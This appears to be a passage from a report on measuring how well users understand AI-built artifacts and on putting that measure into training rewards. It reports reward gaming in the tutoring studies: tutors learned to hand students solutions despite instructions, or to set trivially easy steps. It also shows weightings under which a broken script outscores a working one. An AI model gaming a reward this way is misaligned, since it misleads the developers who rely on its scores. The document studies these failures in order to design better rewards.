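Guessing raises scores and hides differences in what people know. Agent users picked their own snippet from a pair 59% of the time. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer 18% of the time. The same calculation turns the chatbot group's 96% into 92%, so a gap of 37 points in scores could reflect a gap of 74 points in knowledge. Offering more options reduces the problem, and asking people to supply a number, such as 4,950, almost removes it.

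### Easy questions and open answers

A test on which most people get full marks can't separate those who barely understand from those who understand thoroughly. In the experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, the median score without AI was 100%. They argue that this ceiling would have shrunk the measured loss, so their estimate of 6 percentage points is cautious. This seems right, since people who wrote their own code couldn't score above 100% however well they knew it.

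The undergraduates showed almost no loss, averaging 85% without AI and 82% with it. Martin-Lopez and colleagues suspect some of the tasks were the reason. Many of these students worked on web services with detailed requirements, which left them few choices of their own and o1 little to ask about. That may not be purely a flaw in the test, because a user who has specified nearly everything has fewer hidden decisions to discover. The shop manager's request, by contrast, left open what counts as a full payment.

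How much a ceiling matters depends on the purpose of the probe. If the aim is to find out whether managers know enough to run the script safely, full marks are good news. But a probe that everyone passes is useless for comparing two assistants.

The format of the questions may matter too. Using AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.45 on open questions and by 0.61 on questions that required participants to locate a piece of code, though the second loss was not statistically significant. Someone who would otherwise get 90% right would score about 80% on the open questions and 85% on the code-location questions.

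The data don't establish that open questions measure understanding better than locating questions do. They plausibly could, since a patient user can often find a line by searching the file but can't find a justification that way. But the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, running from 0.23 to 0.88 for open questions and from 0.34 to 1.08 for locating ones. Martin-Lopez and colleagues note that splitting data in two can make a real effect lose statistical significance.

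### Remembering and looking up

Oertel and colleagues admit they can't be sure that finding planted errors measures comprehension. Their participants often recognised an error because they remembered the original, especially in code they had written alone. Combining those reports with the share of errors they found gives a rough breakdown of all the errors planted:

| | Self-written code | AI-assisted code |
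|---|---|---|
| Found by remembering the original | 52% | 27% |
| Found in some other way | 36% | 53% |
| Missed | 12% | 20% |

On these numbers, memory accounts for the whole advantage of self-written code. But the experiment can't separate memory from reasoning, so it doesn't show that people reasoned better about the AI-assisted code. Someone who remembers that a plus sign used to be a minus doesn't need to work out what the line should do, though they might have managed it easily.

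Oertel and colleagues reply that memory and understanding both help people work on code, so a measure that mixes them is still useful. Their point is fair for a repair made the same afternoon, but memory of the exact text fades quickly. In the experiment by Bergh and colleagues, 85% of the students without ChatGPT could accurately quote a line of their code straight after the session. Two days later only 65% could, although their score over all ten questions had dropped by only one point.

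A test of error-finding should also count false alarms, because a user who marked every line would find every error. In code that participants had written themselves, 3 of the 127 lines they marked contained no error. The count was 4 of 116 in AI-assisted code and 17 of 134 in code they had never seen. People who had worked with the assistant missed some errors but rarely marked correct lines, which suggests that they had a fairly sound idea of what the program should do.

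Letting users open the artifact makes memory matter less, but they may then need a lot of searching to score well. In a study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, participants switched between files an average of 87 times while answering questions about AI-assisted code, compared with 34 times for code written without AI. The AI-assisted programs were longer, but participants also switched more often per line. They also took longer to answer, a median of 14 minutes instead of 11, but that difference was no longer significant after adjusting for session order. Whether the extra searching matters depends on how quickly the user will need an answer.

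### Scores that partly grade the user

The programming friend would probably do well on a probe about the invoice script even after conversation A, because he can read the code. The manager might do worse after conversation B, even though it explained far more. A raw score therefore depends on both the user's skill and the conversation.

In the experiments on code, skill often mattered more than the tool. Oertel and colleagues had participants rate their own programming ability from 1 to 5. Each extra point was associated with a 37% reduction in the time they needed per error, while writing the code themselves instead of using the assistant reduced that time by 22%. Among the agent users Balepur and colleagues tested, a background score 10 points higher was associated with a comprehension score 5 or 6 points higher.

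Differences between people remained even after researchers adjusted for education and experience. In the model by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, a participant one standard deviation above average had about 2.4 times the average odds of answering correctly, while giving up AI multiplied the odds by about 1.7. An assistant could therefore easily look better at explaining than one that explained more, just because more of its users tend to answer correctly.

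A baseline can help to correct for this. The tester measures what users can do beforehand and subtracts that score from their later one to get a gain score. Users can't answer questions about a script that doesn't exist yet, but the tester can instead measure their general skill first and then compare users who started at the same level. Balepur and colleagues prepared two questions for each skill in their background quiz and gave each student one of the two, so that a later quiz could test the same skills with different questions.

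Another option is to ask what the user expects. Before the conversation, a tester could ask the manager for the smallest payment that should settle an invoice of 5,000, and afterwards for the smallest payment that will settle it. The manager in A would say 5,000 both times, while the manager in B would change the answer to 4,950. This is only an illustration of an untested method. Its weakness is that the first question might prompt the manager to ask the assistant about short payments. That would improve the conversation, but the tester would no longer learn how it would have gone without the question.

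Gain scores are also noisier than the scores they come from. Suppose a user has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. Luck alone gives a five-question score a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 25 points. Users who start with a score near the maximum also have little room to improve it.

Raw scores are useful for judging whether the manager can safely run the script, because that depends on what they know at the end, however they learned it. Gains measure what the conversation added, so they are better for judging how much credit the assistant deserves. A conversation with an expert can be a complete success and produce no gain, because the expert may already have understood the result.

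### Whether a score predicts later work

The most convincing evidence that a probe measures understanding would be that people who do well on it go on to do better work on the artifact. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues comes closest to providing this, because the students answered the comprehension questions before extending their games.

Background knowledge and the choice of tool explained only about 5% of the variation in how well students did on the extension. When the researchers also included the accuracy of each student's first version and the comprehension score, the share explained rose to 34% according to the paper's text, or 22% according to a figure caption. Because they added both measures at once, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the comprehension score.

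A separate model of the same data does link comprehension to performance on the extension. Students with stronger backgrounds did better, and in the model, their better understanding of their code accounts for most of that advantage. This is what one would hope to see if the questions measured something useful, although it is only a correlation.

Balepur and colleagues also combined all 12 questions into one score, so their result doesn't show whether knowing what a function is for predicts later work better than recognising its name. The task came a few minutes after the quiz, so it doesn't show how people would cope a month later. A better test would question users about scripts they depend on, then record over the following months who notices a wrong result and whose changes break something.

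### Asking users how well they understand

Asking users to rate their own understanding would be much easier, and in the experiments on code this worked better than one might expect. In the study by Oertel and colleagues, people who rated their understanding of a program one point higher on a scale from 1 to 5 needed about 20% less time per error. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, ratings explained roughly a third of the variation in comprehension scores and a fifth of the variation in scores on the extension.

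The ratings were less useful for comparing self-written code with AI-assisted code. Of the 33 participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues, 18 rated both the same, 12 rated their self-written code higher and 3 rated it lower. Many ratings were also already at the maximum, with 24 people giving the top mark to their self-written code and 17 giving it to the AI-assisted code. Equal ratings weren't necessarily wrong, because the programs were short and the average difference in errors found was small. But an assistant's developers could easily miss a modest loss of understanding if they relied on ratings like these.

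A stronger reason for caution comes from Rozenblit and Keil (2002), who asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the participants first learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding would look like on a seven-point scale. After rating the items, they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding again.

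People rated their understanding of how something works lower after trying to explain it than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers have found the illusion in children and adult experts.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English usage contributes to this confusion, since someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press. A manager who can start the script and read its list may sincerely claim to understand how it works. The question "Could you say which payments it will accept?" would be harder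 to misread.

*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding after someone has explained something to them. They may also mistake what they could easily look up for what they know, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this will become more common as people turn to search engines and AI. The manager in B, who has just read a clear page of explanation, could be a good example of both.

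The two bodies of evidence are compatible because ratings can put people in roughly the right order even if nearly everyone's rating is too high. The programmers had also just built and tested the code they were rating, whereas few people who rate their understanding of a zipper have ever made one. Ratings may therefore help to identify which users understand least, but they are a poor way to decide whether someone understands enough. If a tester wants a rating as well as answers, Rozenblit and Keil's results are a reason to ask for the rating last.

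### How testing changes what people know

People who expect a test may work differently from those who don't. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff studied this in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) with a picture-copying task. Participants rebuilt patterns of 12 everyday objects on a tablet, but couldn't see the original and their copy at the same time. They could memorise several objects at a time or keep switching back to look. Switching back repeatedly is a form of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce mental effort.

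In the first of three experiments, each with 172 people, half the participants had to wait two seconds whenever they opened the original. They opened it less often and did worse on the copying than those who could look freely, but they remembered the patterns more accurately in a surprise test. This resembles the trade-off in the experiments on code, where people with AI finished more of the task but knew less about it.

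Forewarning helped only under certain conditions. In the second experiment, offloading still harmed memory when participants knew a test was coming and could choose how much to offload. In the third, Grinschgl and colleagues forced some participants to offload as much as possible. Those who also knew about the test avoided almost all the harm, apparently because they used the saved effort to learn the patterns.

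A user of an AI assistant is usually closer to the second group, because they can decide how much to leave to the machine. Knowing that questions will follow may therefore not be enough to make the manager learn the 1% rule. The comparison is loose, since remembering where a picture goes is far simpler than understanding a script.

Answering questions also teaches. To show this, researchers have one group restudy material while another spends the same time being tested on it, a design that *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* describes. Because the time is equal, any later difference must come from the testing. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites two reviews that found average benefits of 0.50 and 0.61 standard deviations. With the smaller benefit, a typical person in the tested group would later outscore about 69% of those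 who restudied. A third review found a benefit of 0.40 when people had to apply what they had learned to something new.

Being tested tends to help people more when they learn the correct answers afterwards and when they can recall more of the material during the test, according to *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching*. One review found that people learned more from multiple-choice questions than from short-answer questions, but another found the reverse.

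This is good for users but complicates measurement. When Bergh and colleagues repeated their questions two days later, the averages had barely changed, but the first round of questions may have slowed forgetting in both groups. Balepur and colleagues showed students parts of their own code in the comprehension questions just before asking them to extend it, which may have made the extension easier for some. A developer who wants to know how users do without such questions has to leave some users unquestioned and check on them later.

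### Answers and marks from an AI

A probe does not measure a user's understanding if the user gets another AI to answer it. Martin-Lopez and colleagues excluded two people for using AI when it was forbidden, even though experimenters were watching the room. Balepur and colleagues expected people to break a complete ban, so they gave them a restricted chatbot instead. Five students still tried to get around its restrictions with their prompts.

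Even occasional cheating would make users seem to understand more than they do. If users would get 60% right on their own, but one in ten copied perfect answers from a chatbot, the average would rise to 64%. This 4-point error is large when the loss a developer wants to detect may be only 6 points. The cheating that distorted the average most would also be the hardest to notice, because a full set of correct answers looks like excellent understanding.

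Marking adds further errors, though people can mark open answers consistently. Martin-Lopez and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong and disagreed about only seven of roughly 1,050. The three markers in the experiment by Bergh and colleagues didn't know which students had used ChatGPT, and their agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Assistants with many users would need a model to do this work. Balepur and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed almost perfectly with a human marker, scoring 0.96 on a similar scale. But Gemini was comparing code with a checklist, deciding, for example, whether the page was centred. That agreement doesn't show that a model can judge whether a manager's loose description of the matching rule is good enough, which could be much harder.

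Random marking errors mainly make people look more alike. Suppose a model marks one in ten right answers wrong and one in ten wrong answers right. A user who answers 80% of questions correctly would score 74% on average, and one who answers 40% correctly would score 42%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. A consistent bias is worse because asking more questions wouldn't correct it. If the model gave polished prose higher marks, an articulate manager would outscore a bookkeeper who knew just as much.

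### How much a few questions can show

Even with perfect questions and marking, short tests leave a lot to luck. Suppose a user has a fixed chance of answering each question correctly, and the answers are independent. The chance of passing is then:

| Chance on each question | All of 3 right | At least 4 of 5 right | At least 8 of 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 19% | 5% |
| 80% | 51% | 74% | 68% |
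| 95% | 86% | 98% | 99% |

A user who would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly passes the strict three-question test about half the time. If the same user took two such tests, the results would differ half the time. If passing instead required at least four correct answers out of five, the results would differ 39% of the time.

Ten questions don't solve this for the 80% user, who is exactly at the pass mark and could easily pass or fail. They do help with the 50% user, who now passes 5% of the time instead of 19%. Developers have to decide which mistake is worse. For the hospital dosing sheet, approving someone who doesn't understand it is more dangerous than asking a competent pharmacist a few more questions.

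Averages over many users are more dependable than one user's score, so a short probe can help compare assistants even when it has too few questions to judge one person fairly. Suppose one assistant's users had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and another's had a 74% chance. With five questions per user, a comparison would need roughly 150 users of each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Differences in skill between users would raise that number.

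Real questions aren't fully independent, either. If five questions all depend on the 1% rule, a manager who doesn't know it will tend to get them all wrong, so the tester learns little more than from one question. A total score can also hide the most important mistake. If the pass mark is four out of five, a manager who answers 5,000 to the question about the smallest payment but gets the other four right passes without knowing the rule.

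It would be better to treat that question separately and require a correct answer. Five questions are too few to reliably grade someone's understanding of a whole script, but one good question can show whether they know a particular rule. A manager who knows the rule but makes an arithmetic mistake can explain how they got their answer.

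## What testing costs, and whether simulated users can replace it

In the study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, o1 wrote eight or nine questions for a typical task, and people who had used AI took a median of 14 minutes to answer them. That is about 100 seconds per question. At that rate, a five-question probe would take a little over eight minutes.

Time spent on questions reduces the time the assistant saves. Participants spent a median of 43 minutes coding with AI and 63 without it, so 14 minutes of questions would use up most of the 20-minute difference. Even that difference is doubtful, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed the effect of AI to vary between sessions. On Oertel and colleagues' smaller tasks, the assistant saved about ten minutes, and five questions would use up most of that too.

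Martin-Lopez and colleagues rejected live interviews because they would be slower still. An AI examiner can question everyone at once, but each user still has to take the exam, which could last 16 minutes in the system Sarne and colleagues tested. A pharmacist approving a dosing sheet might reasonably spend that long, while the shop manager might put up with only one question.

### Who refuses to answer

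Three of the people Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited never opened the questions, although they had agreed to take part and experimenters were in the room. A manager who wants to go home can close the window. If the questions appear after every conversation, some users will click through them at random and others will switch to an assistant that doesn't ask any.

Refusals also distort the results if the people who refuse understand less than those who answer. Suppose half of an assistant's users would get 90% of the questions about their scripts right, and the other half would get 50%. The true average is 70%. If 60% of the first group agree to answer but only 20% of the second, the measured average is 80%.

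Now suppose a better assistant leaves three-quarters of its users with a good understanding. The true average is 80%, but with the same refusal rates the measured average would be 86%, so a real improvement of 10 points would look like 6. Refusals could also make the measured average too low, since experts may be the least willing to answer questions they find obvious.

Missing data does less harm to a comparison when it affects both sides equally, as a smaller accident in the same study shows. Sixteen of the 69 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, stopped the timing software by mistake. Each extra year of programming experience multiplied the odds of having a usable record by 1.83, so the timings over-represent experienced programmers. But records were about as likely to be missing with AI as without it, so the comparison between the two is probably sound. Refusals would be a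 bigger problem, since users might refuse because the assistant had left them confused.

A developer can reduce the problem by asking users rarely and keeping the questions few. The developer can also pay a random sample of those who refuse to answer, then compare their scores with those of users who agreed the first time.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new assistant has lowered the share of correct answers from 88% to 82%, about the loss that Martin-Lopez and colleagues measured. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If every answer is independent, the number needed for each assistant is

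7.85 × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 550

where 7.85 reflects the two error rates, the bracket measures how much single answers vary, and 0.06 is the difference to detect.

Five answers from one person are not independent, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the others right. If the correlation between a user's answers is 0.2, the developer needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many answers as if they were independent, or about 1,000 answers, from 200 users, for each assistant. This correlation is fairly cautious, since the differences between participants in Martin-Lopez and colleagues' model imply a correlation of about 0.19 on the model's own scale, and less for plain right and wrong answers.

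At 100 seconds per question, those 400 users would spend about 56 hours answering, which would cost roughly 1,100 dollars at 20 dollars an hour. Asking 1,100 people one question each would take only about 31 hours, because a new person's answer adds more information than a fifth answer from the same person. It would also annoy each person less, but it would reveal little about any one user.

A company with many users can afford this testing. If its assistant had 100,000 conversations a day and asked users questions after one in 50, it would get 400 responses a day even if four out of five people refused.

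### Why training needs far more

Training uses many more conversations than a comparison does. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor mathematics. One run used about 2,000 of 10,000 problems, with eight simulated dialogues on each, or about 16,000 dialogues in total. The run took 48 hours on four processors and cost about $400.

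If real people had answered five questions after each of the 16,000 dialogues, their answers would have taken about 2,200 hours and cost 44,000 dollars at the same rate of pay. These totals don't include the time or pay for holding the dialogues.

People would also be too slow, even with a larger budget. The run updated the tutor about 300 times, roughly once every ten minutes, and each set of dialogues had to come from the latest version. A person would need most of those ten minutes just to answer the questions.

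The training method also compares several conversations about the same problem. A simulated student can start over each time, but a shop manager who learns about the 1% rule in one conversation will still know it in the next. A developer would therefore need eight managers with the same task and similar knowledge, but real users bring their own tasks.

### A simulated manager who can read the code

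Giving the quiz to the language model that already plays the user during training would be easier than testing people, but the score could be misleading. In conversation A, the model playing the shop manager can see the script. It can probably read the code well enough to find the 1% rule and answer 4,950, even though the assistant never mentioned the rule. Conversations A and B would then get the same score, which is the failure a comprehension term is supposed to fix.

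Telling the model to act like someone who can't program may not be enough. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated users stay in their role. In the test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A real user who wanted to know wouldn't have the answer, so a simulated user fails by trying to give one. Models trained on real users' messages stayed in the role better than assistants prompted to play a user, and, surprisingly, models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users.

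The choice of simulated user can change the results considerably. In one comparison, GPT-4o helped simulated users with coding and mathematics. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when the user was an assistant model prompted to play the part, and 57.4% of the time when the user was a model trained to write like real people, who phrase things indirectly and leave out details.

A developer could hide the script and show the simulated manager only the assistant's messages. The manager would probably answer 5,000 in A and 4,950 in B, correctly distinguishing the two. Nobody seems to have tested this design, but it could cheaply catch an assistant that adds a rule without mentioning it.

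A test with a simulated user would measure whether the answer is in the messages, not whether a person would take it in. A language model can find one sentence on the third page of an explanation as easily as on the first, but a manager reading at the end of a long afternoon may not get that far.

### Tutors trained on what a simulated student can solve

The tutoring experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues shows what happens when a reward depends on a simulated learner's answers. The tutor is the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-3.1-8B plays the student. They discuss a problem with a single numerical answer for up to 16 turns. The student model then writes eight solutions, and the reward is

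reward = solve rate + (teaching score − 1) × λ

The solve rate is the share of the eight solutions that reach the right answer. The teaching score comes from a third model, which checks whether the tutor gave the answer away and whether its messages were short, natural and left most of the talking to the student. The score is 1 if the dialogue passes every check and 0 otherwise. Here λ is the penalty for failing, not a penalty on tokens.

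If a tutor gives only hints and the student then gets six of the eight solutions right, the reward is 0.75. If the tutor states the answer and the student gets all eight right, the reward is 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for giving the answer away. Giving the answer away is therefore the better strategy when there is no penalty, but its reward falls to 0.25 when λ is 0.75.

The trained tutors behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. On 500 new problems, the results included:

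| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate | Dialogues that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the solution in nine dialogues out of ten, despite instructions not to. Larger penalties mostly reduced both the giveaways and the gains, but the trend was uneven, so small differences between similar penalties may be due to chance. Tutors with low penalties also found shortcuts, such as solving nearly all of the problem and leaving the student a sum like 2 + 3.

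The prompt for the student's final test contains the whole conversation, followed by an instruction to write a complete solution. If the conversation included the answer, the student can copy it, so the solve rate can't be used to distinguish learning from copying. The penalty discourages the most obvious way of exploiting this, but it doesn't change the test.

For the same reason, the table can't show which tutor teaches people best. Google's tutoring model LearnLM 2.0 got the highest marks for teaching and gave the solution away in fewer than 1% of dialogues, but the student's solve rate rose by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest it may have withheld too much help. Alternatively, struggling might have helped a real student remember more a week later, which this experiment couldn't detect.

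Judging only the manner of teaching would be worse. When the researchers removed the solve rate from the reward, the student improved by only 7.6 points. One dialogue they present as good teaching ends in a wrong answer. In the problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key by mistake, gets 9, and needs to know what the squaring key would have given. The original number was 81, so the answer is 6,561. The tutor patiently leads the student to 81 and congratulates it. Checking the student's answer would catch this error, which a judge of teaching style could easily miss.

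An assistant that makes scripts has a different job from a tutor. The manager wants to be told about the 1% rule, not led to it through hints, so it would make little sense to penalize the assistant for giving the answer away. But the assistant, like a tutor, still needs a test that the user can't pass by copying. Asking about an invoice amount that never came up in the conversation would help with real users. It would help less with simulated users, because a language model can calculate 1% of any amount.

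Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one student model and have not tested the tutor on real students. They also say that a true test of learning would take place later and require students to apply what they had learned.

### Rewarding a predicted answer

Another way to train a tutor is to predict how the student will respond, without running the rest of the conversation. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, gathered several possible tutor messages for each point in a dialogue. One model estimated the chance that the student's next reply would be correct, and GPT-4o marked the message against a list of teaching principles. The combined score was

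score = λ × chance of a correct reply + (1 − λ) × teaching mark

with λ normally at 0.5, so that both parts counted equally. Training then taught a small model to prefer messages with higher scores.

The predicted chance of a correct reply rose to 65% with the trained tutor, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. The trained tutor's teaching mark was almost the same as GPT-4o's. But it raised the predicted chance mainly by setting easier tasks. In one dialogue about the profit on strawberries, GPT-4o asked the student to recalculate the total, and the model predicted a 59% chance of success. The trained tutor asked for 50 divided by 2, and the prediction rose to 84%.

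Breaking a problem into smaller steps can be good teaching, but a student who can halve 50 hasn't shown that they understand profit. This is another reason not to let the assistant choose the questions in a probe.

The predictor was moderately accurate. Given one reply that turned out right and one that turned out wrong, it rated the right one as more likely to be correct 76% of the time. But GPT-3.5 played the students in the test dialogues, so the predictor was predicting another model's mistakes.

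Two volunteers also ranked the messages by how likely each was to get a correct reply. On average they preferred the trained tutor's messages, but their agreement with each other was only 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the predictor averaged 0.08. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students the most significant limitation of their work.

### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

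Some of the same researchers later examined simulated students directly. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,900 online math chats between trained human tutors and middle-school students. At each student turn, a model had to predict what the student would say, and the researchers compared its prediction with the real reply.

One of the models was GPT-4.1, with instructions adapted from the tutoring experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one about 2% of the time. Smaller models trained on real dialogues made the same mistake 5% to 8% of the time. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in that dialogue, GPT-4.1 matched only 19% of the mistakes.

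Matching an exact mistake is a very strict test, since the same child might make a different one on another day. A simulated student could be useful for training if it made the right kinds of mistakes at the right rate, without matching each one. But the prompted models got the rate wrong too: they answered correctly too often. They also wrote longer and tidier messages than the students, whose messages averaged about four words.

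Simulated users that answer correctly too often would be a serious problem for a comprehension probe. The manager who thinks the script looks up each bank charge has a plausible but false belief. Simulated users that rarely form such beliefs would make bad explanations look adequate. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend testing any educational AI on real students before widespread use.

Work on simulated users of coding agents is closer to the shop's situation. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built them from 89 recorded sessions. For each session, a model listed what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. The simulated user used this list to respond to a new agent. Another model rated the simulated user's replies 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's. When the simulated user had to write three replies in a row, the rating fell to 44.9.

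That was the best result among the simulators tested on the original recordings, and it may be good enough for comparing how much correction different agents need. But it would be little use for measuring comprehension, because the list includes standards based on results the user accepted without comment. If a manager accepted the 1% rule because nobody had mentioned it, the simulated manager could treat the rule as something the manager wanted.

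### A predictor trained on real answers

A developer could instead question a few thousand real users and train a model to predict their answers. The model would read the request, the artifact, the conversation and one question, then estimate the chance that the user would answer correctly. It could then score other conversations without questioning more users. No one seems to have published a predictor of this kind for people's understanding of an artifact, so this is only a sketch.

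The nearest published system predicts user satisfaction. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to rate each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5 before responding. On 909 conversations that real people had rated, the predicted ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.40, depending on model size, so the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in people's ratings.

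Even such weak predictions worked as a training reward. An assistant trained on them met 41.4% of the requirements in a set of test tasks, up from 28.8% before training. Using a separate judge model for the reward gave almost the same result, 41.1%, but needed more than twice the computation. But another AI graded the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that real users would be more satisfied.

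These ratings would also miss the 1% rule, because the researchers told the model that wrote the training examples to consider only what a user could realistically judge. This is sensible for predicting satisfaction, since people can't be unhappy about a fault they haven't noticed. But to predict comprehension, a model has to estimate what the user has failed to notice.

Such a predictor could look accurate while learning nothing about explanations. Suppose half the users are programmers, who answer 90% of questions correctly, and the rest answer 60% correctly. A model that only recognised programmers from the way they write would rank a correct answer above a wrong one 70% of the time, counting ties as half, which is close to the tutoring predictor's 76%. But the model would be useless for training, which compares conversations that share a task and a simulated user, so they differ only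 in the assistant's behaviour and not in the user's skill.

The most important test is therefore an experiment in which the developer randomly gives some users the explanation in conversation B and others the plain script from conversation A, then questions them all. A useful predictor should correctly estimate the difference between the two groups, including when it is zero. A third group, given 600 tokens about column headings, would show whether the predictor scores B higher just because it is longer.

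The predictor also has to work on people and tasks that weren't in its training data. If conversations with the same manager appear in both the training and test data, it could score well on the test by memorizing that manager's patterns. Its estimates should be right on average for each kind of user. People who write very short messages may understand the result well, and a model that treated "ok thanks" as a sign of confusion would underestimate their understanding.

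People who refused the original questions are a harder case, because the predictor is trained only on those who answered and may overestimate what the others know. Paying a random sample of refusers would give the developer some answers to check this against.

Even after the predictor passed these tests, the developer would have to keep questioning real users, because training changes the assistant and so produces conversations unlike those the predictor learned from. Checking the original assistant and ten later versions, with 200 users for each, would require 2,200 people and about 300 hours of their time, a small fraction of what it would take to question someone after every training conversation. If the predicted score rose by 10 points between two versions while real users did no better, the developer should stop using that score for training.

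## How a comprehension term changes the reward and what an assistant would learn from it

A developer with a trustworthy comprehension score, whether from users' answers or from a predictor, must combine it with the rest of the reward. The formula determines how much working code the assistant can give up for a better-informed user, and which shortcuts raise its reward. Balepur and colleagues list joint training on task completion and understanding as future work. The following formulas are illustrations, since no published collaborative assistant appears to use any of them with comprehension.

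### Five ways to include comprehension

Let comprehension run from 0 to 1, like the task score, and let cost be the penalty for tokens. A developer could then use:

- a weighted sum: reward = task score − cost + w × comprehension, where w is the weight on comprehension
- a product: reward = task score × comprehension − cost
- a pass mark: reward = task score − cost if comprehension is at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise
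- a constraint: the highest average of task score − cost that keeps average comprehension at 0.7 or above
- a gain: reward = task score − cost + w × (comprehension after − comprehension before)

Suppose the shop manager's comprehension of the invoice script is 0.3 after conversation A and 0.9 after B. Both scripts pass their tests, and B's extra page carries a penalty of 0.06. In two more conversations, C and D, the manager understands the script perfectly, including what is wrong with it, but C's script passes only half its tests and D's passes none. For simplicity, A, C and D have no penalty.

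| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comprehension term | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum, w = 2 | 1.60 | 2.74 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pass mark of 0.7 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |

In a weighted sum where w is the weight on comprehension, B gains 0.6w over A from the manager's better understanding and loses 0.06, so it beats A once w exceeds 0.1. But when w exceeds about 1.43, D's script, which fails every test, beats A's working one, because D scores w and A scores 1 + 0.3w. C overtakes A at a lower weight, about 0.71.

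The penalty that Wu and colleagues use for code would raise the deduction for B's page to 0.30, and B would then need a weight above 0.5. Only weights in the narrow range from 0.5 to 0.71 would reward explaining a working script without also rewarding partly breaking it.

A good weight can be hard to find. In the training runs that *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes, the score from running tests stayed low and erratic, and easier terms such as correct format or syntax usually supplied more of the total reward. The paper warns that these terms can raise the reward while correctness hardly changes. A comprehension score that rose more smoothly than the test results could have the same effect.

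The product rules out D, because a task score of zero cancels everything else. But it gives A only 0.30 for a working script, less than C gets for a half-working one. A gentler version is

reward = task score × (1 − w + w × comprehension) − cost

With w at 0.5, B scores 0.89, A 0.65, C 0.50 and D zero, which seems like the right order. B still beats A at any weight above 0.1, and D can't win at any weight. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes a method with similar logic called Posterior-GRPO, which gives credit for a model's reasoning only when the reasoning leads to correct code.

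### Where the pass mark, the constraint and the gain differ

Under a pass mark, A's working script scores no better than one that fails every test. Raising the manager's comprehension from 0.3 to 0.6, or from 0.7 to 0.9, also earns no credit, so an assistant would learn to explain just enough to pass. It might not learn even that if every conversation in a training group falls below the mark, because they would all score zero and the algorithm would have no difference in scores to learn from.

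Noise in a short probe distorts the pass-mark reward most. Suppose the manager answers five questions and needs four right to pass. With w at 0.5, one careless answer changes the weighted sum by 0.1 and the product by 0.2. It changes the pass-mark reward by either nothing or B's entire 0.94.

With so few questions, users near the pass mark can easily pass or fail by luck. A pass mark alone therefore seems better suited to a longer test for deciding who may approve a dosing sheet than to training an assistant.

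Noise affects the constraint least, because errors in single scores mostly cancel out in an average. The developer also doesn't have to guess a weight, because training can raise the weight on comprehension while the average is below 0.7 and lower it while the average is above. If A and B were the only options, the highest-reward way to meet the constraint would be to give B to two-thirds of users and A to the rest.

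The constraint doesn't specify which users have to understand the result, though. If a programmer needs one sentence and a manager needs a page, the assistant can meet its target most easily by explaining things to programmers. A separate target for each kind of user would help, provided the developer knows how to group users.

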